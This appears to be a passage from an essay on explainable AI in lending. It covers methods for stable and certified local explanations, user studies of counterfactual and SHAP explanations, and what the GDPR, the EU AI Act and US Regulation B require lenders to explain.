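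### Making local explanations more stable

Dhurandhar also works on local surrogates, the simple models that LIME fits around an input. In *Is This the Right Neighborhood?* (2022), he, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Karthikeyan Shanmugam studied how to choose the samples for fitting these models, aiming to produce accurate explanations with fewer queries.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* introduced another method, LINEX, which uses several neighbourhoods at once and treats them as players in a game. Each neighbourhood has its own set of weights, and the sum of all the weights is the explanation. The players take turns:

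1. A player looks at the total of the other players' weights.
2. It chooses its own weights so that the overall sum fits its neighbourhood as well as possible, but no weight may go beyond a limit γ in either direction.
3. The next player does the same, and the game ends when nobody's weights change noticeably.

A further limit on the overall sum keeps the explanation short. The end point is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve its fit by changing only its own weights.

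Suppose there are two neighbourhoods and one feature, with γ = 5. If the best slope is 3 in the first neighbourhood and −2 in the second, the first player keeps raising its weight and the second keeps lowering its own until they reach 5 and −5. The weights sum to 0, so LINEX drops the feature. If the best slopes are 3 and 2, the players end at 5 and −3, and the feature gets a weight of 2, the smaller of the two slopes. LINEX thus removes features whose effect changes sign between neighbourhoods and gives the rest a conservative weight.

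Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on tables, images and text. Its explanations were much more stable than LIME's and about as faithful to the model. When it used randomly altered samples, its explanations were sometimes nearly as good as those from methods that use realistic neighbours, which take a lot of resources to produce.

Reporting faithfulness is important because an explanation that gave every feature zero weight would be perfectly stable but useless. LINEX can still mislead when the model is erratic. If a lender's score rises with income up to £50,000 and then falls, an applicant earning £50,000 may see no weight on income. She could conclude that income doesn't matter, although earning more or less would lower her score.

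Luss and Dhurandhar address the stability of PPs in *When Stability Meets Sufficiency* (2024). Their path-sufficient method starts from the whole input and gives a series of ever smaller sufficient explanations, instead of only a minimal one. For the rejected applicant, the series could start with late payments and debt together and end with late payments alone. She would see that both are on her record and that the late payments alone would have been enough for a rejection.

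### Certifying where an explanation holds

An explanation is easier to use if one knows how far it reaches. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around an input in which the explanation stays accurate. In a cube of half-width w, every feature may vary by up to w in either direction. The condition is

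h(e(x), g(x)) ≥ θ for every x in the cube

where g(x) is the model's output, e(x) is what the explanation predicts, h measures how well they agree, and θ is the lowest acceptable agreement. Their algorithm, Ecertify, needs only query access. It samples inputs from a cube and tries a larger one if all of them pass. If any fails, it tries a width between the failed cube and the last one that passed. The same explanation can then serve everyone inside the final cube, which saves queries. Comparing the sizes of the cubes is also a way to compare explanation methods.

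Uniform sampling can miss a small bad area, so Ecertify also has an adaptive version, which CELL later borrowed. The adaptive version samples around several centres, keeps the half with the worst agreement, and samples more densely around them. If the explanation is a constant, such as "rejected", the problem becomes finding how far an input can move before its class changes, which is also studied in research on adversarial attacks.

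The guarantee is probabilistic. With Q uniform queries, the chance of finding an input whose agreement is within ε of the worst in the region is at least

1 − exp(−Q·F)

where F is the share of the region that contains such inputs. If F is 1%, then 1,000 queries miss all of them with a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000. If F is 0.01%, the bound allows a miss about 90% of the time. Small shares arise easily in many dimensions. With 20 features, a cube half as wide as the region fills only about a millionth of it. Dhurandhar and colleagues derive better bounds for adaptive sampling when a centre falls close to the worst area. They also report that their methods were accurate and scaled much better than a search adapted from research on attacks.

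A trust region can show an applicant how far she can rely on an attribution. Suppose she earns £30,000, the lender requires £45,000, and the region extends only to £34,000. The attribution is then not guaranteed to hold at £45,000.

### When the model changes

A counterfactual used as advice has to remain valid until the applicant can act on it. Freiesleben describes a person who works for years to reach the recommended salary, but the bank rejects her again because she is now older or because it uses a different model.

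Equally accurate models can also disagree from the start. Suppose no past applicant had late payments, high debt and a guarantor all at once. The lender could then replace its rule with one that makes the same decisions except that it rejects this combination. Both rules would be equally accurate on all the lender's data, but the explanations for our applicant could differ:

| Explanation | Original rule | New rule |
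|---|---|---|
| Add a guarantor | approved | still rejected |
| Clear late payments and debt | approved | approved |
| Smallest PP | late payments, or debt | late payments, or debt |
| Smallest PN | a guarantor | none |
| SHAP for L, D and G, all-zero baseline | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| SHAP for L, D and G, independent features | 1/12, 1/12, 11/24 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

The explanations that changed all depended on the model's output for a kind of applicant that the lender had never seen. SHAP with independent features also queries the model on this kind of applicant, so the guarantor's share falls from 11/24 to 1/6. Checking whether a counterfactual resembles real cases can therefore help predict whether it will hold under another model, even if the check is of little use for understanding how the present model works.

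A counterfactual just across the decision boundary may also fail if the model changes. If the lender raises its income threshold from £45,000 to £46,000, a counterfactual of £45,000 fails and one of £47,000 still works. Similarly, Freiesleben notes from research on attacks that adversarial examples farther from the boundary transfer better between models. CEM can add a margin through κ, and Wachter and colleagues' search can do so through a higher target score. With the £47,000 counterfactual, however, the applicant would have to earn £2,000 more than the present model requires, even though the threshold may never rise.

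## Do the explanations help people, and what does the law require?

Researchers can measure whether an explanation is valid, realistic and stable without showing it to anyone, and many do no further evaluation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Delaney and colleagues that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any user evaluation. The claim that contrastive explanations suit people therefore rests mostly on the philosophy and psychology that Miller collected, and much less on tests of the software.

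An explanation might satisfy the rejected applicant, help her predict how the lender's model would treat a different application, or help her make a better decision about what to do next, such as whether to look for a guarantor. Each of these effects needs its own test, because people can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

### Which explanations people prefer

Luss and colleagues tested the pertinent positives (PPs) and pertinent negatives (PNs) of CEM-MAF on 200 people. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only people who worked in information technology. Each participant completed 24 trials of the following kind:

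1. The participant saw a photograph of a celebrity and the network's prediction, for example that it showed a young man who was smiling.
2. An explanation appeared below it, without the name of the method. The participant rated its usefulness on a five-step scale, which ran from not understanding the explanation to completely understanding which features the network had used.
3. A second explanation, from a different method, appeared below the first. The participant rated how much it added.

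In the first survey, 100 people compared CEM-MAF as a whole with LIME and Grad-CAM. In the second, another 100 rated the PPs and PNs separately. CEM-MAF came out slightly ahead, mainly because of the PNs. People rated the PNs the most useful and the PPs about as useful as Grad-CAM's explanations. They also reported learning more when a CEM-MAF explanation followed one from LIME or Grad-CAM than when it came first.

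The PNs had the advantage of being given in words, such as "make-up" or "oval face". The other methods highlighted parts of a picture, and viewers had to work out what those parts meant. Luss and colleagues suggest that this directness made the PNs more useful, and propose adding text to the other explanations. The participants may have preferred words to highlighted patches, which has little to do with contrast.

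The comparison with LIME has a similar problem. Luss and colleagues let LIME highlight only as many patches as the PP contained, but participants found pictures with few patches less useful, so the limit may have lowered LIME's ratings. That preference is also a problem for PPs, which are supposed to be as small as possible. All these ratings measure how well participants thought they understood the network, and nobody was tested on predicting what it would do.

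A loan applicant may also need an explanation to give good advice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) examines whether the usual measures of quality, such as closeness to the original input, match what people want. After a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, 41 people took part in a two-day study with realistic credit applications. The results support weighting changes by how hard each person finds them, because an applicant may find a change harder than the designer of the method assumed. Barocas and colleagues likewise object that distances in the data hide assumptions about effort.

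### Do people explain contrastively themselves?

Eberle and colleagues found only limited evidence, in the words that people marked in biographies, that people naturally explain things contrastively. If people did, a preference for contrastive explanations would be less surprising. Eberle and colleagues warn that the marked words show how people justify an answer they have been given, which may differ from how they would have reached it.

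They also found that naming the foil makes almost no difference to a model's attributions when there are only two classes. On positive and negative film reviews, the words that one attribution method picked out with and without a foil had an agreement score of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Evidence for "positive" is already evidence against the only alternative. The lender's model also has two classes, so attributions for "reject" and "reject rather than approve" would probably look much the same. The foil is obvious in such cases, so a counterfactual adds only the change to the input.

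Contrastive explanations could help readers even if people don't produce them by default. Eberle and colleagues cite two studies that favour them. Paranjape and colleagues (2021) found that people considered contrastive explanations more useful in a commonsense reasoning task. Yin and Neubig (2022) asked people to predict a language model's behaviour and concluded that contrastive explanations were more intuitive and more fine-grained.

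However, the smallest change may not be the contrast people have in mind. According to Röber and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues found that when people made their own counterfactuals for images, these were broader and more typical than the ones algorithms produce. A person asked to turn a 3 into a 5 would presumably draw a proper 5, while a search stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer. This supports methods that aim for typical examples, such as the prototypes of Van Looveren and Klaise, at least for explanations to ordinary readers.

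### Predicting what the model will do

Röber and colleagues tested whether explanations taught people to predict a model of Dutch house prices. The model was a random forest with ten features, including living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. They assigned 236 crowd workers at random to one of four groups, which saw:

- no explanation,
- SHAP values,
- a point counterfactual, which gives one value for each changed feature, or
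- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values.

For example, a point counterfactual might give an income of £45,000, while an interval counterfactual might give a range of £45,000 to £50,000. The model in this study predicted house prices rather than classes, so the counterfactuals showed what would have lowered its estimate by €50,000.

The participants first practised on 20 houses, seeing the model's prediction and the explanation for each. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the features and guessed both the true price and the model's prediction. After each guess, they saw both answers and the explanation. None of the three kinds of explanation made people significantly better at guessing the model's prediction.

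One reason may be that the group without explanations also saw the model's prediction after every guess, so it could learn from examples. The task may also have been a factor, since ten features are a lot to keep track of. Participants earned £1.50 for about 25 minutes, plus a chance of a £50 gift card, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that some may have lacked the motivation to study the explanations closely. But few loan applicants would study 40 explanations either, so the result casts doubt on the idea that reading a few counterfactuals teaches people how a model works.

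Earlier results were mixed. Röber and colleagues list five studies in which point counterfactuals improved people's performance on a task, and three that could not confirm an improvement, including one by van der Waa and colleagues (2021). A study by Warren and colleagues (2022) appears on both lists. When asked instead how useful or satisfying they found counterfactuals, people have consistently answered favourably.

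People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without an explanation that the language model had given of its own earlier answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. Their accuracy hardly changed:

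| Type of follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses a presupposition | 36% | 40% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is four more correct predictions. The predictions were "yes" or "no", so random guessing would have got about half of them right. GPT-4 explained its answers in words, and a SHAP chart or a tested counterfactual might do better. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat high ratings or readers' confidence as evidence of understanding.

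### Making better decisions

The first 20 houses in the study by Röber and colleagues tested a different ability. Participants could see the model's prediction and had to estimate the true price, so the explanation might have helped them judge how far to trust the model. The table shows how much each explanation changed the size of their errors compared with no explanation, in standardised units after a statistical transformation:

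| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the intervals reduced the errors by a statistically significant amount. But the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, and the estimates for points and intervals are close together. Röber and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that they "firmly establish" the superiority of intervals.

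Röber and colleagues interpret this result as better understanding of the model, but participants could also have improved their estimates by staying closer to the model's prediction. The last part of the study makes the second interpretation more plausible. For each of 30 houses, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. People who had seen intervals chose the model more often than people who had seen no explanations, while SHAP and point counterfactuals made no significant difference. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, all groups relied on the model about equally often.

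Relying on the model was usually sensible in this experiment because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the results can't show whether intervals would help someone notice a bad prediction. A lender's employee needs that skill most, because an explanation that only increases trust would also increase trust in the model's mistakes.

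In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications with eleven attributes. One group worked alone. A second group saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar past applications, SHAP values, a rule from the Anchors method, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided eight more cases, of which the model got five right and three wrong.

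Cau and Spano predicted that SHAP would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the result was not statistically significant. Because they tested five hypotheses of this kind, they required a p-value below 0.01 for each. The p-values for SHAP (0.035) and counterfactuals (0.015) were both above this threshold.

Cau and Spano nevertheless report in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. This result comes from an unplanned later analysis that separated cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. The estimated effect of counterfactuals on the log-odds of a correct decision was 0.87, with 0.84 subtracted when the model was right. If wrong predictions are the reference case, as is likely, the benefit was 0.87 when the model was wrong and only 0.03 when it was right. Counterfactuals would then have helped people overrule the model when it was mistaken and made almost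 no difference otherwise.

A bank would want that effect from an explanation. A counterfactual could produce it if it showed an odd decision rule, such as a loan decision that depended on an irrelevant detail. But Cau and Spano emphasise a different interpretation, that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions. Each participant also saw only three wrong predictions. A new experiment would have to test the effect before anyone relied on it.

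Participants rated the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP values, although the counterfactuals had the more promising effect on their decisions. The difficulty may have come from having to compare three altered applications with the original. One participant who found the counterfactuals helpful still remarked on how many attributes changed. Among those who saw SHAP values, eight called them helpful and ten wanted to know how the program had arrived at the weights.

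Prior knowledge may also matter. Cau and Spano cite a study by Wang and Yin (2022) in which people predicted whether offenders would reoffend. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. For people who knew something about the subject, showing each feature's contribution met more of these aims than counterfactuals did.

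In the house-price and loan experiments, participants used a model and had to judge its predictions. Neither experiment put them in the position of a rejected applicant, who already knows the decision and wants to change or dispute it. Counterfactuals were designed mainly for such applicants, so the modest results in these experiments don't settle whether counterfactuals would help them. Neither experiment included PPs or PNs.

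### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and lets them contest such decisions. When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, they doubted that the GDPR created a binding right to have an individual decision explained. They recommended counterfactuals as something organisations could provide even without such a right.

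The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made the right more concrete in an Austrian case, C-203/22, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

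The answer of 27 February 2025 has several parts:

- The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
- If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a rule.

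The second part comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, but it is optional. Under the judgment, as quoted by the legal publisher Lexxion, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible, so another explanation might also satisfy the GDPR.

The first part goes beyond what Wachter and colleagues recommended. A single counterfactual tells the applicant about the features it changes and nothing about the others. For the applicant with late payments (L), high debt (D) and no guarantor (G), the explanations discussed so far would meet the Court's two points to different degrees:

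| Explanation | Features it identifies | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all-zero baseline | L, D | none given |
| SHAP, independent features | L, D, G | none given |
| Closest counterfactual | G | add a guarantor |
| Both minimal counterfactuals | L, D, G | add a guarantor, or clear L and D |
| PP and PN from CEM | L or D, and G | add a guarantor |

Only the pair of counterfactuals identifies all three features and also shows what would have changed the decision. It also shows how the features work together, because L and D appear together. SHAP values with an all-zero baseline would leave out the guarantor, although the model used it. Conditional SHAP values could instead credit a feature that the model had ignored, which would make a description of the data a lender "used" false.

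The words "actually applied" are also a problem for LIME, because a poor local fit would describe a procedure that wasn't used on the applicant. This is less of a problem for the firm that owes the explanation than for an outside researcher, because the firm usually has access to its own model and doesn't have to treat it as a black box. It could use exact SHAP values or an abductive explanation where the model allows them.

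It is also not obvious what counts as a "different result". The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the part of the judgment that defines the right as covering the use of personal data to obtain a specific result, "such as a credit profile". Dun & Bradstreet produced the credit assessment, but the phone company refused the contract. A customer might therefore learn how different data would have changed her score without learning whether the new score would have got her the contract. Fernández-Loría and colleagues based their criticism of attribution on this distinction between scores and decisions. Explaining what would have got her the contract would require both Dun & Bradstreet's model and the phone company's rule for using the score.

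Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the association that represents the country's financial service providers about people's right of access to information on credit scoring.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules apply most clearly when a computer makes the decision by itself. Many lenders leave the final decision to an employee who has seen a model's output. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers such cases. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most that assess a person's creditworthiness. If a decision has a significant adverse effect on someone, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this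 right.

"Main elements" suggests a short list of the facts that mattered most, which an attribution, an abductive explanation or a PP with a PN could help to supply. The article also requires an account of the system's role, but not of what would have changed the decision. An explanation of the classifier alone is not enough to establish that role. If an employee rejected the applicant partly because of something in her letter, the model's SHAP values would explain only the model's contribution.

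### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as later amended, entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal ones. These are the "principal reasons" in the title of the paper by Barocas and colleagues.

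The rule developed alongside scorecards, which give an applicant points for each factor and add them up. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose that a scorecard contains these two factors:

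| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Debt | 10 | 30 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on payment history and 20 short on debt, so debt is the first reason. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 12 points short on payment history and 8 short on debt, so payment history is the first reason. The commentary accepts both methods.

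This is why attribution is a natural choice for American lenders. For a scorecard, the shortfalls are the interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the background distribution. A random forest or neural network has no separate points for each factor, but SHAP still gives each feature a share. The choice of background has legal consequences because it can determine whether the applicant's notice mentions her missing guarantor.

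Regulation B requires less than the Court of Justice in one respect. The lender doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have led to approval, and under the commentary it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time. The rule doesn't require a counterfactual, though one would be more helpful to her and a lender could use one to find reasons.

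None of these EU and US rules requires a pertinent positive (PP) or a pertinent negative (PN). A PN can provide the information the Court of Justice suggested, because it is a change to the data that would have produced a different result. Some applicants have no PN, so the lender would have to give them an ordinary counterfactual. A PP such as "late payments" is specific enough to supply one of the reasons Regulation B requires, but a notice based on that PP alone would omit the applicant's debt.
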